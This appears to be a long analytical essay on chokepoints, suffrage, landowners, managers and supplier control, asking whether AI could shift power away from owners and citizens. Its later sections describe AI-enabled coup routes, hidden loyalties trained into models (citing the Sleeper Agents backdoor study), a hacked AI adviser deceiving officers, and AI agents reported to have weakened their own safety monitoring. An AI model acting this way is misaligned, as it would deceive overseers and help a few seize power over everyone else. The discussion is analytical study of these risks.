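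The use of oil in 1984 supports Mitchell, because a second fuel made it easier to do without the miners. In 1921, coal connected the miners to the railwaymen just as it had before, but the railwaymen refused to strike. Their refusal and the Nottinghamshire miners who kept working support Labban, who thinks Mitchell's theory leaves out parties, newspapers and shared ideas. The defeats also show that a chokepoint is a temporary advantage. A government that expects a stoppage can store fuel, find substitutes or train replacements, and each successful strike gives it another reason to do so.

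Coal companies can also remove the chokepoint without changing fuel. The historian Johnson (2022), in *Forum on Carbon Democracy Part 2*, asks what points of leverage remain now that coal comes from surface mines and travels on mile-long trains. Surface mines use huge machines in the open air, so coal, like oil, now needs few workers, and they work under close supervision.

### Did the threat of unrest widen the vote?

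Several European countries extended the vote before the great wave of coal strikes began in the 1880s, which weakens the claim that coal strikes won the vote. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) lists the main extensions of the right to vote in Europe from 1820 to 1938. France and Switzerland adopted wide male suffrage in 1848, and the new German Empire did so in 1871. Britain had passed three of its four major reforms by 1884. Norway and Denmark had hardly any coal mines, yet they extended the vote no later than many coal-mining countries.

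Belgium fits the theory best. It was a major coal producer, and miners were prominent in the general strike of April 1893, which within days led parliament to grant all adult men the vote. Richer and better-educated men got extra votes, however. Another general strike in 1902 failed to remove those extra votes, and Belgian men gained equal votes only after the First World War.

A broader version of the claim is that elites share power when they fear a revolution, whether or not workers can stop the coal supply. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that a threatened elite extends the vote to the poor, rather than just handing out money, because the poor would not trust it to keep paying. The poor can threaten revolt only in some years, and the elite has no reason to pay in the others. The vote lets the poor tax the rich every year.

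In a simplified version of the model, T is the most the elite can transfer to the poor in a year, q is the chance that the poor can threaten revolt in any future year, and β is the value today of one pound next year. If the poor can revolt now, democracy is worth T/(1 − β) to them. A promise to pay T now and in every later year when they can revolt is worth T + βqT/(1 − β). Dividing the promise by the value of democracy gives:

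promise ÷ democracy = 1 − β(1 − q)

Suppose β is 0.95. If the poor can threaten revolt in one year out of ten, the promise is worth about 15% as much to them as democracy. If they can do so in nine years out of ten, it is worth about 90% as much. If a revolution would give the poor half as much as democracy would, an elite that rarely faces threats must extend the vote to prevent a revolution, while an elite that often faces them can stay in power by paying the poor.

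So well-organised workers may get welfare instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and introduced a welfare state decades before becoming a full democracy in 1919. German men could already vote for the national parliament, but it could not appoint ministers. The labour reforms that followed the coal strikes of 1889 fit the same pattern. Mitchell treats welfare and the vote as parts of one victory, but in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, miners who could strike in any year might have received benefits because they were strong enough to make the elite keep providing them.

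The threat of revolution is hard to measure when no revolution follows, so Aidt and Jensen look at revolutions in other countries. A revolution in Paris could make the Danish king fear one in Copenhagen, but Denmark's voting laws are unlikely to have caused the revolution in Paris. Aidt and Jensen recorded 42 revolutionary events, used the 16 largest for their main results, and in one measure gave more weight to those nearby. One extra event in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries. The odds of a major suffrage reform that year were also 75% higher, which would raise a 4% chance of reform to nearly 7%.

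The effect was stronger closer to the revolution, as one would expect if fear caused it, and it remained after they allowed for income, urbanisation, education and war. This is good evidence for the threat of revolution in general but weak evidence about coal, because several of the largest events, in 1820, 1830 and 1848, took place long before miners could stop an industrial economy. A 2007 study by Kim, covering twelve Western European countries from 1880 onwards, came closer to testing the effect of strikes. According to Aidt and Jensen, the link it found between strikes and voting rights does not hold after allowing for lasting differences between countries or for changes that affected all of them at once. Kim's study covered strikes of all kinds, so coal strikes in particular may still have had an effect, but this leaves Mitchell's argument with little statistical support.

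Elites may also have had their own reasons to extend the vote. Lizzeri and Persico's *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* shows how most of the elite could favour extending it even without a threat from people excluded from voting. When few people vote, politicians can win by doing favours for individual members of the elite. With a larger electorate, they have to offer programmes that benefit many people, and most of the elite may prefer those programmes to competing for favours.

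Another explanation, which Aidt and Franck trace to the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb, is that one faction of the elite expects the new voters to support it. The usual example is Britain in 1867, when the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli passed a reform more radical than the Liberal bill he had helped defeat a year earlier. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that this would have been a poor way to win elections. The reform increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns but only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and the party lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think Disraeli was limiting the damage from a change that popular pressure had made unavoidable after riots in Hyde Park in 1866.

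Fear and competition could also work together. Aidt and Jensen point out that a revolution abroad might strengthen the reformers in a divided elite, who could warn their opponents of the consequences of refusing reform. The threat would then matter only because some people in power already wanted change. Wars may also have widened the vote, for reasons that had more to do with soldiers than miners.

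### Dockers against automation

A dispute over automation at American ports has revived the question of chokepoints. On 1 October 2024, dockers walked out at 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, the first such stoppage there since the 1970s. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), says it represents more than 85,000 people there and elsewhere. Rojas (2026) explains in *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts* that a port works like a queue. When the cranes stop, ships wait at the quay, more ships wait outside, and containers pile up on equipment that other goods need, so each hour costs more than the one before.

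The union wanted a large pay raise and a ban on automated systems. EconoTimes' *2024 U.S. Port Strike Put Automation Ban Alongside Wage Talks* reports that the essayist Noah Smith thought the employers were close to accepting the pay demands on the second day of the strike, which left automation as the harder issue. On the third day the two sides agreed on a raise of about 62% over six years, and the dockers returned to work while talks on automation continued. They reached a full agreement in January 2025.

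The dockers met a very different government response from the strikers at K3. President Biden could have asked a court to suspend the strike for 80 days, but he declined five weeks before a national election. In December 2024, while the talks on automation were still under way, President-elect Trump publicly took the dockers' side. Like the Iraqi oil workers, the dockers had a chokepoint, but they also had votes and a legal right to strike. This reverses the order of events in Mitchell's account, since the dockers already had political rights, which made their leverage safer to use.

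The contract runs until September 2030 and gives the dockers less than they asked for. According to Rojas, it bans only cranes that need no human at all. In terms of the four powers, the dockers gained a veto over one kind of machine, while the companies that run the terminals still direct the work. Such a ban does not by itself preserve jobs. If one person in an office watches over four cranes that each used to have a driver, every crane still has a human watching it, but a terminal with 40 cranes needs 10 people instead of 40. Those 10 could still stop the terminal if nobody could replace them.

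A separate dispute on the West Coast shows how few workers can threaten to disrupt a major port. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen were negotiating a new contract at Los Angeles and Long Beach, the busiest container port complex in the United States. They make up about 2% of the workforce there, and they check trucks and employees at the terminal gates and guard important cargo. Their employers' association said a strike would disrupt terminals handling about 85% of Long Beach's cargo and 33% of Los Angeles's (MarineLink, *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations*, 2026). By 20 November, when an extension of the old contract was due to run out, more than 110 trade associations were calling for a deal (Schuler, *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike*, 2026).

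These watchmen have far more leverage per person than the coal miners had, but like the four specialists in the invented plant, there are so few of them that meeting their demands costs employers little. Badge readers and cameras can also do part of their work, such as checking who may enter. The more cargo a strike at the gates holds up, the more the terminals stand to gain from automating the gates before the next contract expires.

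## Do owners keep control when someone else runs production?

Owners can keep control of production that someone else runs if they can judge the results, replace whoever runs it and rely on the courts to back them. English landlords did this for centuries. Tenants farmed most of their land, hired the labourers and sold the harvest, while the landlords collected rent and governed the country. People who expect humans to stay in charge of an AI-run economy imagine a similar arrangement, in which AI systems do the work and people live on the profits from the companies, machines and land they own.

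The landlords' later history is also often cited against that expectation. When industrialisation began, landowners held most of Europe's capital and dominated its governments. Within 100 to 200 years they were a minor political force in most industrial countries, including several that had no revolution. Some writers on AI conclude that people could lose their dominance in the same way, even if they began with all the capital and nobody used force.

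### Why landowners fell behind

Before industrialisation, capital was mostly farmland. The new fortunes came from mills, mines, railways and ironworks, and owning the fields around a cotton mill gave a landlord no share in the mill. The argument is that AI could likewise make computing power, or something nobody trades today, more valuable than the assets people now own.

Landowners could have sold fields and bought shares in the new industries, but it is hard to invest in a whole economy while it is changing. A modern index fund mostly holds large, publicly traded companies, while much of the growth in an industrial revolution comes from new or private firms. Many early manufacturers started with a small loan and used the profits from each factory to build the next, so they had little reason to sell shares.

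Landowners still had sites to rent out, but they knew too little about manufacturing to charge what the sites were worth. Suppose a landlord has three riverside plots, and three manufacturers could pay up to 100, 70 and 30 a year for one. If he knew these figures, he could charge each tenant the maximum and collect 200. He doesn't know how much a mill earns, so he asks the same rent for every plot. The best single rent is 70, which two of the manufacturers will pay, for a total of 140. One of them keeps 30 that the landlord could have collected, and the third manufacturer goes elsewhere. With farms, landlords had a good idea of the yield and could take most of the surplus.

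Small losses of this kind add up. If the original owners lose a fraction *l* of their share of all wealth in each round of growth, their share after *n* rounds is:

share = (1 − l)ⁿ

| Lost in each round | Share after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | Less than 0.001% |

How quickly the original owners lose control depends heavily on how much of their share they lose each round and how long a round lasts, which faster growth would shorten. If they lose 1% of their share each round, they still hold half of everything after 68 rounds, although the argument is sometimes put as if any loss would be fatal. Owners may also fail to notice the decline, because they can grow richer throughout. If the economy doubles each round and they lose 20% of their share each time, after five rounds they are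 about ten times as rich and own a third of the total.

Borrowing was difficult in the eighteenth century, so one would expect landowners, who had money to invest, to be the first to profit from new opportunities. Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, argue that landowners did not make more of this head start because of what parents taught their children. A craftsman earned little during his training and more later, so his parents had reason to teach him patience and hard work. A landowner's son could expect a steady rent all his life, and his parents taught him to enjoy leisure, from music to fox hunting. These habits made little difference until industry began to reward people who worked long hours and reinvested their profits. The theory also predicts that the manufacturers' grandchildren, who inherited money, would take up the landowners'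 tastes, as many did.

Some great landowners did invest early. The Duke of Bridgewater's canal, which opened in 1761, carried coal from his own mines to Manchester, and the Marquess of Bute built docks at Cardiff. Doepke and Zilibotti's explanation also applies less to AI, because their model predicts that class differences in patience shrink once people can borrow and lend easily. An idle heir today can pay a fund manager to invest for the long term. The landlord's ignorance of what a mill could earn is more relevant, since the owner of an AI-run plant may understand the plant even less than the landlord understood the mill.

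### Land, money and office in Britain

British landowners lost their hold on political office before they lost most of their money. Of the 103 men who sat in cabinets between 1830 and 1868, when Britain was the world's leading industrial country, 68 were major landowners. *The changing class and educational composition of the UK political elite* (Bukodi, Evans and colleagues, 2024) reviews older research on cabinets, including political scientist Harold Laski's 1928 study of all 306 people who held cabinet posts from 1801 to 1924. Laski found that aristocrats first became a minority in the years 1906 to 1916, well over a century after the first cotton mills opened.

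*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) finds that hereditary peers' average wealth held up through the farm depression of the late nineteenth century and went into serious decline only from the Second World War. Historians have often dated the aristocracy's decline from the 1870s, when cheap foreign grain began to push down the price of English farmland. The study uses probate grants, the court documents that record what people leave when they die, for every hereditary peer with an available record. The researchers' article in *The Conversation* puts the average at more than £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the twentieth century and about £5 million later.

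The early figures make the old families look richer than they were, because governments were giving peerages to businessmen much richer than the landed peers. This hid a decline between the wars. The probate values also leave out "settled" land, which an heir could use but not freely sell or bequeath, and which made up much of many great estates. The data are therefore good evidence that peers stayed rich, but poor evidence of how the value of their estates changed.

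Politics helps explain why aristocrats' wealth eventually fell. Once they had lost control of the government, they could no longer stop it from taxing them. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8% in 1894 to 80% by 1950. The richest 1% of Britons held about 70% of all wealth around 1900, but less than 20% by the early 1980s. Industrial fortunes shrank along with landed ones, so *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* attributes the peers' decline mainly to postwar politics and taxes, and less to anything peculiar to aristocrats.

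They lost control of the government partly because Parliament gave other people the vote. About 12% of men could vote before the reform of 1832 and 17% after it. The share rose to 33% in 1867, around 55% in 1884 and nearly 100% in 1918. *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) uses votes in the House of Commons to estimate what share of men each member wanted to enfranchise. In 1839, for example, members voted on a petition for universal male suffrage, which would have raised the share of men who could vote from about 19.4% to about 99%. Any member whose ideal share was above the midpoint, 59.2%, should have supported it. Only 46 members did, and 235 voted against.

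Liberals favoured a much wider vote than Conservatives throughout, and members from places with very unequal earnings wanted a narrower one, whatever their party. Basu and colleagues conclude that falling inequality and the First World War made reform acceptable, because politicians widened the vote when keeping people out seemed worse. Industrialisation may have contributed by changing earnings and filling the towns, but the landowners' shrinking share of capital does not fully explain their political defeat. Other people outvoted the landowners. AI systems have no votes, so they could not displace people this way unless people first gave them political rights.

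The House of Lords shows how slowly a formal power can disappear. The Lords lost their veto over most laws in 1911, after rejecting a budget that taxed land. A 1999 act removed most hereditary peers but let up to 92 stay. The House of Lords Library counted 85 who still had seats in March 2026, and their right to sit ended on 29 April. The government gave 29 of them life peerages, so about a third could return.

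In Prussia, the landowning Junkers kept far more power while the country industrialised just as fast. They won tariffs on imported grain in 1879, and a voting system weighted by tax payments protected their influence in the Prussian parliament until 1918. So industrial growth didn't push landowners out of office at a fixed rate. The Junkers' estates ended more abruptly than British estates did, when the authorities in Soviet-occupied Germany seized every holding of more than 100 hectares without compensation in 1945.

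### Would an obedient AI be a better servant?

Critics of the aristocracy analogy point out that many noble heirs are still rich, but these heirs come from the families that survived, so they are a poor guide to what happened to landowners as a whole. The critics are right about Britain, which avoided revolution and had a tiny peerage, with 168 English peers and 154 Scottish ones in 1707. Russia had more than half a million nobles in the 1760s, and their descendants lost their land after 1917.

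Another reply is that aristocrats never had a single common interest to defend. A landlord with coal under his fields gained from industry, even if landlords as a group lost influence. This explains why so few tried to stop the factories, and it could apply to AI too. Each owner who hands a plant to an AI system may profit, while owners as a group become more dependent on whoever controls the technology.

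The most serious objection is that AI systems could be more loyal to their owners than manufacturers were to landowners. Manufacturers had no duty to make landowners rich, and they kept what they earned. An AI system that reliably did what its owner wanted would be more like a manufacturer who worked only for his landlord and gave him all the earnings. If people owned all such systems, the loss *l* in the formula might be close to zero. Owners who could copy the best AI engineer as often as needed would also avoid the problem of finding and keeping talented people, which money has seldom solved. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before SpaceX was founded, and had far more money to spend, yet SpaceX overtook it.

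This objection answers the analogy only if the system obeys its legal owner over everyone else, including its supplier and the state. The essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that an obedient system would make owners easier to rob. It assumes that AI can do all work more cheaply than people, so shareholders contribute nothing and have only a legal claim to the profits. In a war, a government that wanted their factories could take them by changing the names in the share register. The AI systems would keep working for the new owner, and the old owners would have no army to resist with and no skills to withhold.

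Governments that seize companies today often can't run them. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, the British technicians left, Britain organised a boycott and exports almost stopped. AI could replace the technicians in such a case, but it would not solve the problem of a boycott. The essay is less convincing when it treats the state as separate from the rich. Wealthy people finance campaigns, own newspapers and sit in cabinets, and they would probably start to defend their property long before a war. The essay also ignores foreign owners and suppliers, who may be beyond a government's reach. But it is right that legal title to an AI-run plant gives control only as long as courts and police enforce it.

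### What happened when managers ran the company

Professional managers are a closer historical parallel than manufacturers, because they run property that belongs to others. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means examined the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They judged that managers controlled 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth, because no shareholder owned enough stock to challenge them. At the telephone company AT&T, the largest shareholder owned less than 1%.

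Small shareholders stay passive because intervening would cost them more than they would gain. Suppose it would cost $1 million to investigate a company's managers and force a change that adds $100 million to its value. A shareholder with 0.1% of the company would gain $100,000, for a net loss of $900,000. A shareholder with 5% would gain $5 million, five times the cost. Managers can therefore control a company they hardly own as long as its shares are widely scattered.

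James Burnham, a former Trotskyist, took the idea much further in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941). He predicted that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class, and treated Soviet Russia, Nazi Germany and the American New Deal as stages of the same change. He also expected Germany to win the war. In the West, shareholders kept their legal rights, and management control may have cost them less than Berle and Means feared. In a 1983 article, the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland reexamined data from the 1930s and found little sign that manager-controlled companies had earned lower profits.

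Shareholders recovered much of their influence in the 1980s. Investors known as corporate raiders borrowed money, bought companies whose share price was low and replaced the managers. Boards also began to pay executives largely in shares, so that managers would gain when shareholders did. Companies defended themselves with the "poison pill", which makes a takeover prohibitively expensive by letting every shareholder except the raider buy new shares at a discount. Shareholders can also change who runs a company without buying it. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, persuaded larger investors to vote with it and won three seats on the board.

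This recovery took about half a century and was incomplete. Managers still run companies day to day. Index-fund firms such as BlackRock and Vanguard now cast many of the votes at large American companies for millions of savers, who seldom know how the firms vote, so part of the owners' power has passed to a different set of managers. At some technology companies the founders hold shares with extra votes, which is how Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta with a much smaller part of its stock.

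Shareholders could reassert themselves because they had kept the right to dismiss managers, could read audited accounts and could hire replacements from other firms. The owner of an AI-run plant has the same right to dismiss the system running it, but may lack the other two advantages. Profit and output are as easy to measure as before, but if a model is wearing out the equipment to meet this year's targets, the accounts may not show the damage until something breaks. And if only one supplier's system has been trained on the plant, there may be no replacement.

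The right to dismiss a chief executive is also limited when the company needs staff who might leave with him. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the company could not function without its employees. AI systems that did the employees' work and could not resign would have strengthened the board. They would equally have strengthened Altman if he had been the one instructing them.

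### What suppliers can still do after the sale

A supplier can keep some control over a machine long after selling it. In September 2017, as Hurricane Irma approached Florida, Tesla sent an update to some of its cars that let them drive further on one charge. The drivers already owned batteries with the extra capacity, but they had paid for a cheaper version, so Tesla had used software to limit how much of the battery they could use.

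Suppliers usually have this power because of how machines accept updates:

1. The supplier writes new software and adds a digital signature, which it makes with a secret key.
2. The machine downloads the software and checks the signature against a matching key that the supplier stored in it at the factory.
3. If the signature is valid, the machine installs the software and restarts. If not, it refuses.

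A machine's signature check stops criminals from installing their own software, but it also stops the owner. Whoever holds the secret signing key can change what the machine does, and an owner who disconnects the machine to prevent this also loses security fixes.

Several suppliers, or people using their systems, have disabled equipment remotely. In 2022, according to CNN, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of them as far as Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked them remotely. In November 2024, solar inverters from the Chinese maker Deye stopped working for owners in the United States and elsewhere during a commercial dispute over who could sell them there. An inverter converts a solar panel's output into the current that homes and grids use, so the panels supply nothing without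 it.

Software can also enforce a supplier's wishes without a remote command. In 2022, a Polish regional railway's trains would not start after an independent workshop serviced them. The workshop hired a group of hackers called Dragon Sector, who reported finding code that locked a train if it stood too long at certain places, including rival repair shops. The manufacturer, Newag, denied writing any such code and took the hackers to court. If the hackers' account is right, the software took away the railway's choice of who repaired its trains.

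The decision to cut off a customer may come from a government. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services at Nayara Energy, an Indian company with a large refinery, after the European Union sanctioned it over its part-ownership by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The case shows how fast a supplier can act, but the refinery lost only office software and kept its valve controls, so it isn't evidence that Microsoft could have stopped production. Microsoft, an American company, was applying European rules to an Indian customer, so a plant's owner may have to worry about the laws of countries where it does no business.

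Suppliers can stop their customers' work by accident too. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A rival could do the same on purpose by breaking into a supplier's update system, which would give it access to every customer at once.

Local control greatly reduces these risks. In February 2022 an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, but the turbines kept generating electricity because their own controllers needed no outside instructions. An AI model installed on site offers similar protection. If the supplier hosts the model instead, it can switch the model off or replace it with another version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model from ChatGPT overnight and restored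 it for paying customers only after many had complained. The change was an annoyance for chatbot users, but an engineer who has spent months testing one version of a model on a distillation column could not safely accept a replacement overnight.

Control of updates gives a supplier some power to direct a plant as well as stop it. An AI model running a cooling system must balance energy use against pump wear, and a small change in how it weighs the two would alter thousands of later decisions without any manager giving an order. Contracts can restrict what suppliers do, and those who abuse their position risk lawsuits and lost customers. None of the disabled machines described here relied on an AI system. Even so, these cases are the firmest evidence that owners can lose part of their control, because they show that companies have already disabled equipment that belonged to someone else.

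### Could the AI system itself hold control?

An AI system could gain control of a plant without seeking it, if nobody else could run the plant. An owner whose engineers have left and whose operators have lost their manual skills can still order the system off, but production would then stop. The owner therefore has less choice about how to direct the plant, much as a landlord would if only one tenant knew how to farm the land. The system need not make demands as a tenant might, but the supplier, or anyone else who can change its software, is better placed to profit from the owner's dependence.

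A system that resisted its owners would be a different case. In October 2026 ABC News reported OpenAI's account of AI agents that had weakened their own safety monitoring. This is evidence that a safeguard may fail if the agent being monitored can access it. It is not evidence that the agents wanted power, and it doesn't show that they could have kept a factory from its owners.

How far the finding applies to industry depends on what an AI system can access. The model at Yokkaichi cannot rewrite the limits that engineers set for it. A general-purpose agent that helps engineers program controllers might be able to change alarm limits across a whole site, even though it never operates a valve. Neither could access a physically separate safety system that has no connection to them.

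The prediction that wealth will leak to AI systems also assumes that they can keep and invest what they earn. But no country currently lets an AI system own property in its own name, so its earnings belong to a person or an organisation. An AI system could persuade people to hold assets for it, but they could legally keep the money, so the system would have to give them a reason not to. If a legislature allowed AI systems to own companies, the systems would no longer need such people, and the formula for the landowners' shrinking share could begin to apply to everyone.

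## Does it matter whether soldiers and guards can refuse orders?

It matters whether soldiers and guards can refuse orders because armed force can override every other kind of control over production. The Iraqi oil workers at K3 had closed a chokepoint, but they couldn't hold it against machine guns and armoured cars. The Junkers had legal title to their estates, but the authorities in Soviet-occupied Germany took the land anyway. Courts depend on force too, since a judge who orders a general to release a prisoner has no troops of her own. But rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused.

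If AI systems did the fighting and guarding, a ruler might no longer need anyone's consent. This is the most direct argument that AI could concentrate power. It is far from present practice, because armies still consist mostly of people, even if some of their weapons can steer themselves.

### Doing without followers

The fullest account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI systems in place of human supporters. The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Davidson and his colleagues say this is far beyond the AI of 2025. They think heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies are most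 likely to attempt such a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors.

One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Officials and soldiers can stall, resign or tell the press, but an AI system might do none of these. Such a workforce can arise without anyone plotting a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, an AI company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers say these would harm productivity. The system will therefore carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal.

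An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. The head of an AI company could tell AI systems to build this loyalty into each new generation, including those eventually used in weapons. Experiments show that a model can hide what it has learned to do. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But the researchers trained it in openly, so the experiment doesn't show that an executive could do the same without staff noticing. Davidson and colleagues thought this would be very difficult in 2025, but expected it to become easier once AI systems did most of the research.

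The last is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Companies have good reasons to restrict a model skilled at hacking or weapons design, but the few people who can still use it gain an advantage over everyone else. They could use it to hack into an army's machines or to plant hidden loyalties that nobody else has the skill to find.

### How a coup could follow from a badly designed chain of command

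Davidson and colleagues describe several routes to a coup. The simplest needs no hacking or secret plan:

1. During a confrontation with a rival state, an army hurries to buy AI-controlled robots that replace some of its soldiers.
2. The head of state is also the commander-in-chief, so he has a respectable reason to insist that the robots obey him.
3. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which should prevail in a conflict.
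4. The head of state later orders the robots to close the parliament and insists that the order is legal. The robots obey.
5. The rest of the army stays in its barracks.

A takeover would not require a fully automated army. The report points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. The last step is the most uncertain because it depends on what the remaining human soldiers decide to do.

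### Why soldiers join a coup they dislike

Most soldiers take no part in planning a coup, but they have to decide how to respond to one. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that they face a coordination problem. Officers fear both a civil war within the army and being on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do.

A simple model shows why these guesses can matter more than political opinions. Let p be the probability, in an officer's view, that the coup will succeed. Let S be how much better off he is on the winning side than on the losing side, and d the value he places on defending the government. Backing the coup is worth pS to him, and opposing it is worth (1 − p)S + d. He backs the coup if:

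p > 1/2 + d/2S

Suppose d is 2. If the losers face prison or death and S is 10, he will join a coup he dislikes once he thinks it has more than a 60% chance of succeeding. If the losers face only a mild penalty and S is 2, he will not join even if he is certain it will succeed.

Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, often by seizing a radio station and announcing that they have already won. Singh interviewed participants in Ghana's coups and collected data on coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000. Attempts by the most senior officers succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and those by the lowest ranks less than a third of the time. This fits his theory, because generals can shape everyone else's expectations through meetings and orders, without first having to seize a broadcasting station as sergeants do.

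A broadcast can also defeat a coup. In February 1981, Spanish officers held the parliament at gunpoint and sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform that night and said he opposed the coup. Most commanders stayed loyal or waited, and the plotters surrendered the next day.

Robots trained to obey one commander would do so regardless of who seemed likely to win, so he would not have to persuade them that his coup would succeed. Human units would still try to guess the winner, and seeing robots hold the capital might convince them that the coup had succeeded. Plotters could also use AI to mislead them directly. In another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the army supports the coup.

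### Petrograd and Beijing

Soldiers' refusal to obey orders decided the outcome of the uprising that began the Russian revolution of 1917. In early March (late February in the Russian calendar), strikes and protests over bread spread through Petrograd. On Sunday 11 March, soldiers obeyed orders to fire on the crowds and killed dozens of people. A training detachment of the Volynsky Regiment did some of the worst shooting. That night its men agreed not to fire on the crowds again. In the morning they refused to march, killed their commander and went to the neighbouring barracks to get other regiments to join them.

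Tens of thousands of soldiers had joined them by nightfall, and most of the garrison of about 170,000 had done so within a few days. The tsar sent troops from the front, but they never retook the city. His generals advised him to abdicate, and he did on 15 March.

The soldiers who mutinied on Monday had obeyed orders the day before. They were mostly recent recruits who lived in crowded barracks in the city and feared being sent to the front. Once they had killed an officer, they could expect execution unless the mutiny spread, so they had a strong reason to recruit others. In terms of the model, each regiment that joined the mutiny raised the next regiment's estimate of p.

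Troops in Beijing obeyed their orders in 1989. Crowds of residents blocked the first columns that came to enforce martial law in May, and the army pulled back. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters. The authorities removed him and later imprisoned him. His army went in under other officers on the night of 3 June, along with units from several parts of the country. Estimates of the number of people they killed range from a few hundred to several thousand.

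Xu commanded far more men than mutinied in the Volynsky Regiment, but he refused alone and his superiors had time to replace him. A refusal is most powerful when it spreads faster than the government can find people willing to obey. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), studied 323 campaigns against governments or occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and found that they were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. Some of these defections were probably a result of the campaigns' success rather than a cause of it, since soldiers also desert governments that are already losing.

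Guards can affect events without disobeying a clear order. On the night of 9 November 1989, a crowd gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in the Berlin Wall after an official mistakenly announced that the border was open. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of passport control, kept phoning his superiors but got no useful instructions. He finally had the barrier opened on his own authority. An automated gate that opens only for approved passes would have stayed shut until someone changed its settings.

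### The sultan's loyal soldiers

Some rulers have tried to avoid refusals by finding soldiers with no loyalty to anyone but them. Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt from 1240, bought large numbers of enslaved boys, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and had them trained as cavalry. These soldiers, called mamluks, had no family or land in Egypt and depended on their master for everything. His best-known regiment was the Bahriyya.

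Al-Salih died in November 1249, as a crusader army under Louis IX of France was preparing to attack. The Bahriyya played a leading part in defeating it, and the Egyptians captured Louis. The new sultan, al-Salih's son Turanshah, gave important posts to his own followers and threatened the position of his father's soldiers. On 2 May 1250 a group of them killed him. Al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, ruled for about three months before Aybak, a mamluk commander, took the throne. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

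The mamluks had manned the sultan's army, and after 1250 they also ruled the state. They needed no new technology to take power. The decisive act took a day, and the dynasty they displaced never regained Egypt.

Al-Salih made his soldiers loyal to him, but that loyalty did not pass to his heir. A leader with a personally loyal AI army would face a similar problem, since someone else would have to control it after his death. The comparison is weaker on motive, because the mamluks killed Turanshah for fear of losing their positions, and it's uncertain whether AI systems would have such interests. A closer modern equivalent to the mamluks may be the people who train and update an AI army, because they could change whom it obeys. Slave soldiers also don't always overthrow a dynasty. The Ottomans' slave soldiers, the Janissaries, deposed several sultans, but the Ottoman family stayed on the throne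 for nearly a century after the corps was abolished in 1826.

### Mass armies and the vote

States that needed millions of ordinary men to fight may also have given them the vote in return, which would have given their whole class political power.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) explains why states came to need so many soldiers, using data on the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew greatly in the nineteenth century, when railways allowed states to move and supply huge numbers of men. They shrank in the late twentieth century, when missiles and other precise long-range weapons made huge armies less useful. The French Revolution made little difference to the share of the population under arms, although historians often credit it with creating the mass army.

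The study supports the idea that technology determines how many soldiers a state needs, but it doesn't test whether those soldiers won the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni's *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) proposes that elites offer democracy to give citizens a reason to fight hard. Scheve and Stasavage's *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) found that countries that mobilised mass armies in the First World War raised their top income tax rates much more than other countries. This is evidence that mass armies can win concessions from the rich, though the concessions were taxes rather than votes.

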